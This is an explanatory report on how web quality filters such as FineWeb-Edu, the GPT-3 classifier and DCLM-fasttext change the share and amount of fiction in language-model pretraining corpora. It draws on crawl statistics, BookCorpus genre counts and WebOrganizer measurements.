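# How web quality filters change the amount and kind of fiction that language models learn from

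## How fiction gets into a training corpus

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by adjusting its internal numbers to better predict a very large body of text (the corpus). Pretraining produces a base model, which post-training turns into an assistant with a set manner and rules. Most pretraining text comes from the public web, and developers discard most of the web text they collect before training starts. Some of the largest cuts come from quality filters, which are programs that score each document and keep those above a threshold.

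Web quality filters remove some fiction. Novels and stories supply much of a corpus's invented dialogue, character and plot, so the amount that remains could plausibly affect how a model talks and what stories it writes. Roland and So (2026) write in *Generative AI & Fictionality* that engineers commonly believe fiction covers nearly every kind of social exchange a model might need, but that hardly anyone has examined this belief.

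### From crawl to corpus

Most open corpora begin with Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived public web pages since 2007 and offers the archive for free. It publishes a new crawl every month or two. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, or 360 tebibytes of uncompressed content, collected over two weeks.

Developers next process the pages in a fairly standard order. *FineWeb*, a 2024 report from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, gives the amount of text at most stages, counted in tokens (the words and word pieces that a model reads). The first stage is text extraction, in which a program removes menus, buttons and other page elements and keeps the main text. For one crawl, Common Crawl's ready-made text files contained about 254 billion tokens and Hugging Face's own extraction produced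 about 200 billion, but the model trained on the smaller set performed better.

A language check then drops pages outside the language the developer wants, and rule-based cleaning removes pages with faults such as many repeated lines. Across 96 crawls, this left Hugging Face with about 36 trillion tokens. Deduplication, the removal of documents or passages that repeat others, cut the total to 20 trillion. Further cleaning rules cut it to 15 trillion, which form the FineWeb corpus. Hugging Face then made a smaller corpus, FineWeb-Edu, by applying an educational-value filter, a quality filter that predicts how useful a page would be for teaching. It removed 92% of FineWeb and left 1.3 trillion tokens, about one in 28 of those left after the first cleaning.

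In the last step, mixing, developers combine the filtered web text with other sources, such as books, code and encyclopaedias, and decide how much of each to use. The resulting shares are called the mixture. Fiction can therefore enter a corpus either as web pages that get through every earlier step or as whole books that developers add at this one.

### Where stories are on the web

Much of the fiction on the open web is fan fiction, stories that fans write about the characters and worlds of existing books, films and shows. The largest fan fiction archive is Archive of Our Own (AO3), a non-profit site run by volunteers. It held 18 million works at the time of its outage in the autumn of 2026 (Minkel, 2026, *The AO3 Outage Exposed Fanfiction’s Deep Divisions*). Users had added nearly 2.6 million of them in 2025 (Keaten, 2026, *Fans cheer as popular online platform for spinoff stories nears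 full return*).

Self-publishing sites are another source. Smashwords, an ebook shop for independent authors, hosted 556,800 books in 2020. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) catalogued the 411,826 books that the site listed publicly in spring 2021 and found 65,556 free ones, totalling 1.77 billion words. The top tenth of writers by word count wrote 59% of the words in these free books.

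Serial web novels are published a chapter at a time on sites such as Royal Road and Wattpad. A crawler stores pages without grouping them into books, so a long serial probably enters a corpus as separate chapters, with gaps where the crawler did not fetch a page.

Older fiction comes from public-domain libraries, above all Project Gutenberg, whose volunteers proofread books that are out of copyright. *FICSIM* (Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) notes that most models have Gutenberg texts in their pretraining data. The prose is mostly from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. *Fiction Sentence Expansion and Enhancement via Focused Objective and Novelty Curve Sampling* (Safovich and Azaria, 2019) found that its dated English carried over noticeably into the sentences their model wrote.

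To get newer prose, Safovich and Azaria scraped about 600 million words of published twentieth-century fiction that people had posted online. Most books of that age are still in copyright, so much of the fiction posted this way is pirated. The collection was 45% speculative fiction and only 7% romance. The self-published books discussed below have a very different balance, so the fiction a model learns from depends heavily on where the developer collects it.

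### What never reaches the filter

Some stories never reach a quality filter because the sites that host them block crawlers. A site can name the crawlers it wants to keep out in a file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl presents the file as the standard way to opt out and publishes the two lines that block its own crawler, CCBot. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* reported that CCBot had become the scraper most widely blocked by the top 1,000 websites. Blocking is especially common among news publishers. In a sample of 100 news sites described by Search Engine Journal, 79% blocked at least one AI training crawler. Blocking raises fiction's share of the remaining text if sites that host stories block less often than other sites, and lowers it if they block more often.

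Archive of Our Own (AO3) is the best-documented case for fiction. In May 2023, the Organization for Transformative Works' *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* confirmed that Common Crawl had collected text from AO3. The archive's staff had added code in December 2022 asking Common Crawl not to scrape the site again, but they could do nothing about copies already taken. They also limit how fast visitors can request pages, with no exceptions for people building datasets.

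Which AO3 stories a corpus can contain depends on the date of the block. Hugging Face built FineWeb from crawls that run from 2013 to the spring of 2024. The great majority of them predate AO3's request, so FineWeb may well contain older AO3 stories but is much less likely to contain newer ones. A 2023 Gizmodo article put the archive at over 11 million works, so roughly seven million of today's 18 million have appeared since the block. Johnson and colleagues relied on the block to find long stories that models had probably not seen. They took only AO3 works begun after December 2022, but warned that the restrictions guarantee nothing.

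Model output also provides evidence. UBC Allard Law's *AO3 vs AI* describes a writing tool, run on OpenAI's GPT-3, that could write about the Omegaverse in detail. The Omegaverse is an erotic trope (a plot device, character type or phrase that recurs across many stories) with a vocabulary rarely used outside fan communities. This is good evidence that GPT-3's training data included fan fiction, but weaker evidence that it included work from AO3, since other sites host the same type of story. The staff's confirmation is firmer evidence, although they gave no figure for how many works the crawls had captured.

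Logins and default settings keep more fiction out of crawls. AO3 authors can restrict a work to registered users, and PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* quotes Common Crawl's staff as saying that they "do not log in to any websites". On Smashwords, Bandy and Vincent's scraper found about 412,000 books when the company reported more than 565,000. They think this is probably because a default setting hides adult erotica from the public listings. If so, any crawler that accepts the default misses most of that genre. Each crawl also samples only part of the web. The August 2026 crawl averages about 53 pages per host, and although large sites may get far more, a single crawl is unlikely to capture all of an archive of millions of stories.

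Copying weakens all of these barriers, because a site can block access only to its own pages. In April 2025 a Hugging Face user, nyuuzyou, released a scrape of AO3 there. *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)* says it contains about 12.6 million publicly available works. Johnson and colleagues reported that the archive held over 15 million works that year, so the members-only setting seems to protect a fairly small part of it. According to Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, Hugging Face disabled access after a takedown notice, and nyuuzyou then uploaded the data again.

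The same thing happened on a larger scale when a security incident took AO3 offline from 29 October to 15 November 2026. Readers pooled their downloaded stories in shared folders, and mirror sites appeared within days. Cole (2026), in *Vibe Coded AO3 Clone Site Down After Fanfic Authors Buried It*, reported on one that republished scraped stories and sold audiobooks of them until authors sent 2,000 takedown notices in a day. AO3's request to Common Crawl does not apply to mirrors at other addresses. It is unknown whether any crawl captured these copies while they were online.

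### BookCorpus and Books3

Early language models got their fiction as whole books. Around 2014, researchers at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology downloaded free novels from Smashwords for a project that matched films to the books behind them. They took only books of more than 20,000 words, to leave out short stories, which they expected to be noisier. The collection, BookCorpus, contained 985 million words. In 2018 OpenAI trained its first GPT model on it, and Google trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on BookCorpus and English Wikipedia.

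The original researchers and the model builders wrote little about what the books were. Bandy and Vincent obtained the files years later and counted them by genre folder. The table shows their figures for nine of the sixteen genre labels, next to each label's share of all the books Smashwords listed in 2021.

| Label on Smashwords | Files in BookCorpus | Share of BookCorpus files | Share of Smashwords listings |
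|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 2,880 | 26.1% | 16.0% |
| Fantasy | 1,502 | 13.6% | 10.6% |
| Science fiction | 823 | 7.5% | 7.8% |
| Thriller | 646 | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Mystery | 621 | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| Vampires | 600 | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Horror | 448 | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Literature | 330 | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Historical | 178 | 1.6% | 4.5% |

These percentages understate romance's share. The 11,038 files contain only 7,185 different books, because the same book often appears in several genre folders. Bandy and Vincent identified duplicates by file name, and a folder cannot hold two files with the same name, so the 2,880 romance files should be 2,880 different books. If so, 40% of the books in BookCorpus are labeled romance, and under 5% are labeled "Literature".

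Larger collections followed. In 2020 the programmer Shawn Presser assembled a replacement for BookCorpus, with 17,868 books from Smashwords and a smaller share of romance (18%). In the same year he released Books3, a far bigger set of pirated ebooks, and both went into the Pile, a widely used open training corpus. Meta trained its first LLaMA model partly on Books3. Roland and So cite an investigation by the journalist Alex Reisner, who identified about 170,000 books in LLaMA's training set and found that roughly a third were fiction, with Margaret Atwood, Stephen King and Zadie Smith among the authors. A third of 170,000 is about 57,000 books, eight times as many as BookCorpus held, and now from commercial publishers with editors. (The books that developers buy, scan or license today are a separate matter, taken up later.)

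### Pulp, genre and literary fiction

Readers often sort fiction into pulp, genre fiction and literary fiction. Pulp means popular stories written fast and sold cheaply, and is named after the coarse paper of the magazines that once carried them. Genre fiction belongs to a marketed category such as romance or fantasy. Literary fiction is the fiction that critics and prize juries value. A story can be all three, because the first term describes how it was produced and sold, the second its marketed category, and the third how critics received it. Raymond Chandler's early detective stories, for example, are crime fiction that ran in a pulp magazine, and critics now treat Chandler as a major American stylist.

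Corpus labels do not capture these distinctions. The genres in BookCorpus come from Smashwords, where authors apparently choose them, so "Literature" reflects an author's ambition or marketing sense rather than critical standing. One novel, *On the Rocks*, is in both the "Literature" and "Science Fiction" folders. BookCorpus has no label for pulp, although much of its free, self-published fiction might qualify. Labels for web pages are even coarser. WebOrganizer, a scheme that several later counts use, puts short stories, novel chapters, poems and song lyrics into a single category, Creative Writing.

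Fan fiction and published fiction also overlap. Johnson and colleagues note that writers have turned fan fiction into commercially successful novels by changing little more than the names, and that "Enemies to Lovers", a story tag that fan communities made popular, is now a genre on the book-review site Goodreads. They also cite a comparison that found no statistically significant difference in style between fan stories and the books that inspired them. A classifier would therefore probably struggle to separate amateur from published fiction by style alone.

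### Share and amount

Claims that models now train on more fiction, or less, can refer to fiction's share of the corpus or to its amount in tokens, and the two can move in opposite directions. OpenAI trained the first GPT on BookCorpus alone, so fiction's share was close to 100%. The corpus had about one billion words, or about 1.3 billion tokens at the usual rate of about four tokens to three words. If fiction made up 1% of a hypothetical modern corpus of one trillion tokens, its share would be about a hundredth of what it was for the first GPT, but its amount would be ten billion tokens, nearly eight times as much.

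A quality filter can do the reverse, raising fiction's share of the corpus while reducing its amount. Suppose a filter keeps 10% of that trillion-token corpus overall but 20% of its fiction. The filtered corpus has 100 billion tokens, including two billion of fiction. Fiction's share has doubled from 1% to 2%, but its amount has fallen by four-fifths, from 10 billion tokens to two billion. The amplification factor is the share after filtering divided by the share before, which is 2 in this example. A value above 1 means that the filter keeps fiction at a higher rate than other text.

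The amount of fiction in a corpus limits how many different stories a model can be trained on. The share of fiction determines how often it appears in a training run of fixed length, and most experiments on filtering vary only the share. Hugging Face, for example, trained both test models in each pair on the same number of tokens (about 28 billion in most comparisons) and changed only the text those tokens came from.

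## What quality scores reward

Whether a filter raises or lowers fiction's share depends on what its score measures, and none of the widely used filters measures literary merit. In this field, quality means usefulness for training. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) defines it as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining, and treats that prediction as only a proxy for the trained model's benchmark scores. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) found that human quality judgements had only limited value for selecting good training data.

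A scoring rule can still favour or penalise stories as a side effect. Two imaginary pages illustrate this. The romance page is from a self-published novel and shows two former lovers quarrelling in a kitchen, almost entirely in dialogue. The classic page is from a nineteenth-century novel taught in schools and describes a mill town in long sentences. The claims below about how these pages would score are inferred from each filter's design, not measured.

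### FineWeb-Edu's rating prompt

To build FineWeb-Edu's filter, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, rate a sample of 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Rating all of FineWeb this way would have cost far too much, so they trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. The classifier converts a page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and calculates a score from it by linear regression.

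Penedo and colleagues trained the classifier on 410,000 of the ratings and tested it on the other 50,000. Its decisions about which pages score 3 or more agreed fairly well with Llama's, with an F1 score of 82%. (F1 falls when a classifier accepts pages it should reject or rejects pages it should accept.) The filter rounds each score to the nearest whole number and keeps pages with 3 or more, so the real cut-off is about 2.5.

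The prompt given to Llama describes teaching "from primary school to grade school levels". Penedo and colleagues chose this level because they did not want Llama to favour very technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers. A page gets one point for each of five conditions it meets, and the conditions get progressively harder. The table applies them to the two imaginary pages.

| Point | Part of the condition | Romance page | Classic page |
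|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "provides some basic information relevant to educational topics" | Probably not, since a lovers' quarrel covers no school topic | Probably, since literature and social history are school topics |
| 2 | "addresses certain elements pertinent to education" | No | Probably, because schools teach the book |
| 3 | "introduces key concepts relevant to school curricula" | No | Doubtful, because the page describes a town and explains no concept |
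| 4 | "similar to a chapter from a textbook or a tutorial" | No | No |
| 5 | "perfectly suited for teaching either at primary school or grade school" | No | No, because the sentences are too hard for young children |

On this reading, the romance page gets 0 or 1 and the filter drops it. The classic page gets 2 or 3, and the filter keeps it only if Llama gives it credit for being taught in schools. The prompt mentions writing style only to reward clarity and consistency. It gives no points for plot, character or voice, so a brilliant love scene and a dull one should score about the same.

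Writing about fiction fits the prompt much better than fiction does. A study guide to the same classic novel would explain its themes and narrator, and could easily score 3 or 4. Hugging Face's page for the dataset includes a blog essay on independence in Jane Austen's novels that scored 2.75, near the cut-off, and stayed in. If an essay interpreting Austen only just passes, a page of her dialogue may well fail, though one example is weak evidence. Some stories should score higher, such as a fable with a stated moral or a children's story that explains how volcanoes work, because they come much closer to what the prompt describes.

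Scores also depend on the rating model. Hugging Face also tried two models from Mistral. The larger, Mixtral-8x22B, gave scores similar to Llama's, but the smaller, Mixtral-8x7B, gave higher scores and did not fully keep to the scale. The classic page is so close to the cut-off that a slightly higher-scoring model could change the outcome.

### Wikipedia style raises the score

The prompt is about what a page teaches, but the classifier's score also depends on how the page presents it. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested this in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), using 100,000 random pages from FineWeb. They had another model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, rewrite each page in the style of a Wikipedia article, and told it to keep every fact, add none, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar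 classifiers from Nvidia.

All three classifiers gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. FineWeb-Edu's mean rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the Nvidia classifiers' means rose by about 0.4. The abstract reports that FineWeb-Edu's classifier would accept the rewritten versions of about 7% of the documents after rejecting the originals, but the detailed results give 6% for FineWeb-Edu and just over 7% for one of the Nvidia classifiers. Since FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 8% of FineWeb's tokens, a change of style alone could nearly double the amount of text it admits, if the newly admitted pages are of ordinary length.

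One of the published examples is a blog post containing a haiku. In the original, which scores −0.04, the blogger chats about enjoying haiku and invites readers to reply with their own. The rewritten version, which scores 1.79, has headings and describes the blogger in the third person. The poem is the same in both apart from a comma, so nearly two points on a five-point scale came from the text around it. The rewritten post still scores too low to pass, but rewriting raised a chatty review of a chocolate tea from 0.52 to 2.76, which is high enough.

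Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also sorted FineWeb pages into 26 subject areas and repeated the test in each. Scores rose in every area, including "Books and Literature", where about three-quarters of the rewritten pages scored above a threshold slightly below the original median. That category presumably includes reviews and author interviews as well as fiction, so the result does not isolate stories. Applying the test to stories is also a problem, because a love scene rewritten in Wikipedia style becomes a plot summary, whereas a rewritten tea review is still a tea review. If the classifier favours encyclopaedic prose, a novelist cannot adopt that style and still write a scene.

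The classifier may also give fan fiction lower scores because its embedding model can process at most 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 380 words. Unless a developer splits long pages into pieces, the score of a whole chapter depends on its opening. Fan fiction often opens with a summary, a list of tags and a note from the author, so the filter could reject a chapter mainly because of the author's note.

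Some of these faults probably come from Llama's ratings rather than from the small classifier. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students rate 100 documents with the same prompt, three students per document. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly newer version of the original rater. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. The gap still suggests that Llama gives documents more credit for looking educational than a careful human reader would.

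Hugging Face had tried to avoid this kind of bias in FineWeb. According to its notes on the dataset, it did not filter text by similarity to a "gold" source such as Wikipedia, because such filters remove a disproportionate amount of text in some dialects. The ratings seem to have introduced a preference for Wikipedia's style into FineWeb-Edu anyway.

### The GPT-3 filter

OpenAI used a reference-similarity filter for GPT-3. The 2020 GPT-3 paper describes a logistic regression classifier that uses the words on a page but ignores their order. OpenAI trained it to distinguish reference texts from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. The reference texts came from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, which Penedo and colleagues describe as pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes. The classifier gives each page a score *s* between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that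 the page is a reference text.

The filter then makes a partly random decision. It draws a number X from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small values and a few large ones, and keeps the page if

X > 1 − s

The version of the distribution that OpenAI used starts at zero, and the probability that X exceeds a value x is 1/(1 + x)^α. Substituting 1 − s for x gives the probability of keeping a page:

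P(keep) = 1/(2 − s)^α

The parameter α controls how strict the filter is. OpenAI set it to 9, which matched the classifier's scores for WebText. The table shows the effect of this value and two others.

| Score s | α = 1 | α = 9 (GPT-3) | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.2% | 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 19% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 42% | 15% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

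At α = 9, the filter keeps about one in 512 of the lowest-scoring pages, so it would keep about 2,000 of a million chapters that all scored zero. The random draw therefore prevents unusual kinds of text from disappearing completely, whereas FineWeb-Edu's fixed cut-off would remove every chapter that scored below it.

What matters for fiction is how common it is among the reference texts compared with the web. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show this mathematically. An ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of reference texts and web pages, gives a page the score

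s = p_ref / (p_ref + p_web)

where p_ref is the probability of finding such a page among the reference texts and p_web the probability of finding it on the ordinary web. A page therefore ranks high if it is much likelier in the reference set than on the web, even if it is rare in both.

Suppose that fiction makes up 30% of the reference texts and 1% of the web pages, and that the classifier can recognise fiction but nothing else about a page. Every page of fiction then scores 30/31, or 0.97, and has a 75% chance of passing the filter at α = 9. If fiction also made up only 1% of the reference texts, the score would be 0.5 and the chance 2.6%. The result therefore depends heavily on how many novels were in OpenAI's book collection, and the GPT-3 paper does not list the collection's contents. GPT-3 learned about the Omegaverse, so some fan fiction either passed this filter or entered the training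 data by another route.

Including novels in the reference set would not help all fiction equally. Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on web text filtered with several reference sets. With two of these sets, models trained on strictly filtered text were worse at predicting the reference texts than models trained on unfiltered web pages. This is because many reference texts look much like ordinary web pages, so their p_web in the formula is high and they have little effect on which pages are selected. When the researchers divided one reference set into ten groups by score, stricter filtering steadily improved the models' predictions only for the highest-scoring groups.

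For fiction, this suggests that a filter with novels in its reference set would favour the features that make novels unlike the web, such as past-tense narration and old-fashioned vocabulary. A page from a classic novel has plenty of both. A modern first-person romance can read much like a personal blog, so it would probably gain less. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the quality such filters measure is closely related to similarity of style or subject.

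### DCLM-fasttext

Li and colleagues chose different reference texts for DCLM-fasttext, which became one of the most widely used open filters. They trained it on 200,000 positive examples and 200,000 negative ones. Half of the positives came from OpenHermes 2.5, a public collection of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4. The rest came from the Reddit forum r/ExplainLikeImFive, where people ask for simple explanations of hard subjects. Each Reddit example paired a question with its highest-scoring answer. The negatives were random pages from a web corpus that had already gone through rule-based cleaning.

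The classifier is fastText, a fast, simple program that combines evidence from single words and pairs of neighbouring words but has no other information about word order. The filter ranks all pages by score and keeps the top 10%. Li and colleagues also tried Wikipedia, pages linked from Reddit and an imitation of GPT-3's reference mix as positive examples. They chose OpenHermes and the Reddit explanations because the resulting models did best on their main benchmarks.

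Neither source appears to be mainly fiction, but if this filter prefers stories, the reason may be that OpenHermes contains some. It merges more than a dozen collections, mostly of general questions, code and mathematics, but at least two, GPTeacher and Airoboros, include role-play and creative-writing tasks. It is unclear how many of these tasks are among the 100,000 examples that Li and colleagues sampled. Even a small number could matter, because the score depends on how common stories are in the positive examples relative to the negative ones. If stories made up 3% of the positives and 1% of the negatives, the classifier would treat typical story words as evidence of quality.

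GPT-4 wrote most of the stories in OpenHermes, so if this hypothesis is right, a filter that learned from them would favour web fiction that shares GPT-4's vocabulary. It might then score the romance page, with its modern dialogue, above the classic page, whereas the GPT-3 filter would probably do the opposite.

The other possibility is that fiction scores well because it lacks the words that lower a page's score. Ordinary web pages are full of prices, product names, booking details and invitations to subscribe. FastText learns to give pages with such words lower scores, and a chapter of a novel has hardly any of them. If this explanation is right, the filter would favour fiction even if OpenHermes contained no stories.

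Ostendorff found a median DCLM-fasttext score of 0.29 for non-English websites but only 0.0005 for English ones, which makes this second explanation more plausible. The non-English pages probably score well because they share so few words with the negatives, which came from an English corpus. They cannot score well by closely resembling the positives, which are also mainly English, though a little foreign text among the positives would strengthen the effect. The result does not directly apply to DCLM's own corpus, because its developers remove non-English pages before applying the filter.

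Both explanations could be partly right. A fairly small experiment could test which matters more by removing every story and role-play from the positive examples, retraining the classifier, and scoring the same sample of web fiction again. A large drop in the scores would suggest that OpenHermes matters more, while a small drop would suggest that the absence of commercial language does.

### Perplexity filters, multiple criteria and ensembles

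An older method keeps pages that a small language model finds easy to predict. The measure is perplexity, which for a text of N words is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(word | the words before it))

A perplexity of 100 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 100 equally likely words. Penedo and colleagues describe CC-100, a corpus limited to text with low perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia. Wikipedia has little dialogue and no first-person narration, so the romance page should have high perplexity, and the classic page, with its long descriptive sentences, may not do much better. Li and colleagues tested a version whose model was also trained on books and academic papers, which should make both imaginary pages easier to predict.

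Unlike reference-similarity filters, perplexity filters measure only how predictable a text is, without comparing it with the rest of the web. Stock phrases are more predictable than original ones, so among stories of the same period and subject, a perplexity filter should favour formulaic stories over inventive ones. Of all the filters described here, this type is the one whose design gives the clearest reason to expect a bias towards pulp over literary fiction, although no one seems to have tested for it.

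Other developers score several qualities separately. QuRating (Wettig et al., 2024) uses four: writing style, the expertise a text requires, facts and trivia, and educational value. A large model compares two texts at a time and chooses the better one on each criterion. A smaller model then learns a score for each text such that the probability of text A being chosen over text B is 1/(1 + e^(B's score − A's score)). The classic page should be chosen in most comparisons on writing style and in few on facts and trivia. A developer who selects by style would keep many more novels than one who selects by educational value, with the same method and web pages.

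Small changes in the wording of a prompt can have a similar effect. One filter that Li and colleagues tested, AskLLM, has a model answer yes or no to whether a page is suitable for training. The original question requires "some usable knowledge of the world", a standard most fiction would have trouble meeting. Li and colleagues' best version lists several criteria, including whether a text teaches a model to handle open-ended tasks such as writing letters or poems. A poem or story has a much better chance of passing under that wording. They did not adopt AskLLM, which performed worse than fastText and cost far more to run.

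Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus uses an ensemble of three classifiers. Two imitate educational ratings, much as FineWeb-Edu's classifier does, and the third is DCLM-fasttext. Nvidia gives each page the highest of its three scores, then sorts the pages into five quality levels. Taking the highest score helps unusual pages. If the educational classifiers place the romance page near the bottom but DCLM-fasttext places it near the top, it ends up near the top. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz note that Nvidia also rewrites some pages in Wikipedia style after filtering, and a story rewritten this way may lose its narrative form.

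An ensemble gains most when its filters score pages differently, and DCLM-fasttext scores pages differently from most other filters. Ostendorff scored about 460,000 pages with twelve classifiers and found that DCLM-fasttext's scores correlated only weakly with most of the rest. Its correlation with one of Nvidia's quality classifiers was −0.46, so pages that ranked high on one tended to rank low on the other. Some of this difference comes from language, because the sample covered many languages and the two classifiers treat non-English pages in opposite ways. Their scores may match more closely on English prose.

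Ostendorff also measured how similar scores are within a website. In a sample of three million pages, differences between websites accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in scores, depending on the classifier. A large fiction archive, whose pages share a layout and much of their vocabulary, will therefore tend to score well or badly as a whole. How the filter scores a few big sites thus matters for how much fiction a corpus retains, and which kinds.

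### How a model judges literary prose

Language models can rate literary prose very highly when asked about literary quality. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) gave the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 30 short texts, including openings of famous novels, magazine journalism, news, blogs and anonymous forum posts. The model rated each text from 1 to 10 for prose, depth, craft, voice and impact, and gave an overall score. The five novel openings, by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Kazuo Ishiguro, Virginia Woolf and James Baldwin, averaged 9.2. News reports scored about 6, although they were harder to read than the novel openings by standard readability formulas.

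Fame may account for part of the novels' lead. In its reasoning, DeepSeek R1 named the author or book for four of the five openings. Those four averaged 9.5, and the one it did not name, from Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, got 8. Moëll then wrote new passages in the style of each author, and these averaged 8.0. That drop is hard to interpret because the imitations were probably worse than the originals. Moëll also had no human ratings to compare with the model's.

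These scores are a poor guide to what a web filter would do with the same pages. Moëll asked about craft and voice, while FineWeb-Edu's prompt is about usefulness in a primary school classroom. The news reports that DeepSeek R1 rated at 6 contain facts about the world and could easily score higher than Woolf on the educational scale. The sample also included no genre or pulp fiction, so it cannot show how the model would rank the kinds of story most common on the web.

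The filters also have much less information to work with. Moëll rewrote five famous passages to remove one quality at a time and had the model score them again. Replacing unusual words with plain ones lowered the score by only 0.4 points on average, while breaking up the sentence structure lowered it by 2.8 and replacing the author's voice with neutral prose lowered it by 2.3. FastText has almost the reverse sensitivity because it works from words and neighbouring pairs. Its score would change with the plainer vocabulary but would not reflect most of the changes to the sentences. Even if Li and colleagues had trained DCLM-fasttext on prize-winning novels, it would have learned which words those novels use and very little about how their sentences are built.

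## How much fiction is left after filtering

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) labelled a 200-billion-token web corpus by topic and format, and compared the mixture before and after applying each of the two best-known quality filters, FineWeb-Edu's classifier and DCLM-fasttext. Creative Writing, their label for stories, novel chapters, poems and song lyrics, made up 1.9% of the corpus, 1.3% of the text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier selected, and 5.4% of the text that DCLM-fasttext selected.

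A developer who uses the second filter instead of the first therefore gets about four times as much of this writing in a corpus of the same size. The other evidence is older or less direct, but some of it covers what this count leaves out, such as what happens as a filter gets stricter and how a filter scores prize-winning books.

### How WebOrganizer labels a page

These figures use the WebOrganizer labelling scheme. Wettig and colleagues started with 1.64 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text that Li and colleagues had assembled for experiments on data selection. Rule-based cleaning and deduplication cut this by 88%, to 200 billion tokens. The "before" figures describe the text after these steps, so they leave out any fiction that the steps removed.

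The scheme assigns each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The format covers the page's style, purpose and origin.

Wettig and colleagues had Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large open model from Meta, label a sample of pages using each page's text and web address. They then trained a small classifier to imitate it, as Hugging Face had done for FineWeb-Edu, first on a million labels from a smaller Llama model and then on 80,000 from the large one. The classifier can process 8,192 tokens at a time, or about 6,000 words, which is enough for a typical chapter. FineWeb-Edu's classifier stops after about 380 words.

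The labels are good but not exact. Llama's confidence in the format was at least 75% for 79% of the test pages, and the small classifier agreed with Llama on 91.8% of those pages. Agreement was 80.5% for the worst of the 24 formats. The same error rate also distorts a rare label more than a common one. If the classifier wrongly labeled one in 200 pages in other formats as Creative Writing, about a quarter of the pages with that label would be mistakes.

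### Creative Writing before and after

For each filter, Wettig and colleagues took the highest-scoring pages until they had 30 billion tokens, or 15% of the corpus. The table converts their percentages into amounts.

| Selection | Creative Writing's share | Amplification factor | Tokens of Creative Writing | Portion of the original Creative Writing kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus (200 billion tokens) | 1.9% | – | 3.8 billion | 100% |
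| 30 billion tokens at random | 1.9% | 1.0 | 0.57 billion | 15% |
| Top 30 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 1.3% | 0.7 | 0.39 billion | 10% |
| Top 30 billion, DCLM-fasttext | 5.4% | 2.9 | 1.62 billion | 43% |

The last column is roughly 15% times the amplification factor, so a category would need a factor of about 6.7 to be kept in full. DCLM-fasttext discards 57% of Creative Writing even though it nearly triples the category's share. FineWeb-Edu's classifier discards 90%, but random selection would have discarded 85%. Most of the loss under FineWeb-Edu's classifier therefore comes from how much text it removes overall, and only a small part comes from its lower scores for this kind of writing.

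Other formats put these factors in context. The brackets give the amplification factor.

| Format | Before | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing | 1.9% | 1.3% (0.7) | 5.4% (2.9) |
| Nonfiction Writing | 6.6% | 13.7% (2.1) | 11.0% (1.7) |
| Personal Blog | 22.9% | 16.2% (0.7) | 26.0% (1.1) |
| Comment Section | 8.3% | 4.4% (0.5) | 12.4% (1.5) |
| Audio Transcript | 2.5% | 1.7% (0.7) | 5.1% (2.0) |
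| Knowledge Article | 3.6% | 15.2% (4.2) | 6.9% (1.9) |
| Product Page | 11.5% | 4.1% (0.4) | 2.8% (0.2) |
| User Review | 1.9% | 0.2% (0.1) | 1.2% (0.7) |

FineWeb-Edu's classifier treated Creative Writing about as well as blogs, and much better than product pages or user reviews. That is milder than expected from its rating prompt, under which a typical love scene should score 0 or 1 out of 5. One possible reason is that Wettig and colleagues used a 15% cut-off, while Hugging Face kept only about 8% of FineWeb's tokens, so the looser cut-off may have let in stories that would fail in practice. Another is that the Creative Writing label includes poems and old classics that schools teach. Wettig and colleagues did not test either explanation.

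The same filter doubled the share of Nonfiction Writing, which covers essays, memoirs and long magazine pieces. For every token of Creative Writing, the corpus had about 3.5 tokens of Nonfiction Writing before filtering and more than ten afterwards. The educational filter tends to keep polished long-form prose if it is about real events, so the training data still contains plenty of narrative, but much less of it is fiction.

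Under DCLM-fasttext, Creative Writing had a factor of 2.9, second only to question-and-answer forums at 3.2. This is probably partly because fiction contains little commercial language. But product pages, site listings, company pages, ads, support pages and legal notices made up about 28% of the corpus, and removing all of them would raise the share of everything else by a factor of only 1.4. The filter must therefore also rank stories and poems above most other non-commercial text.

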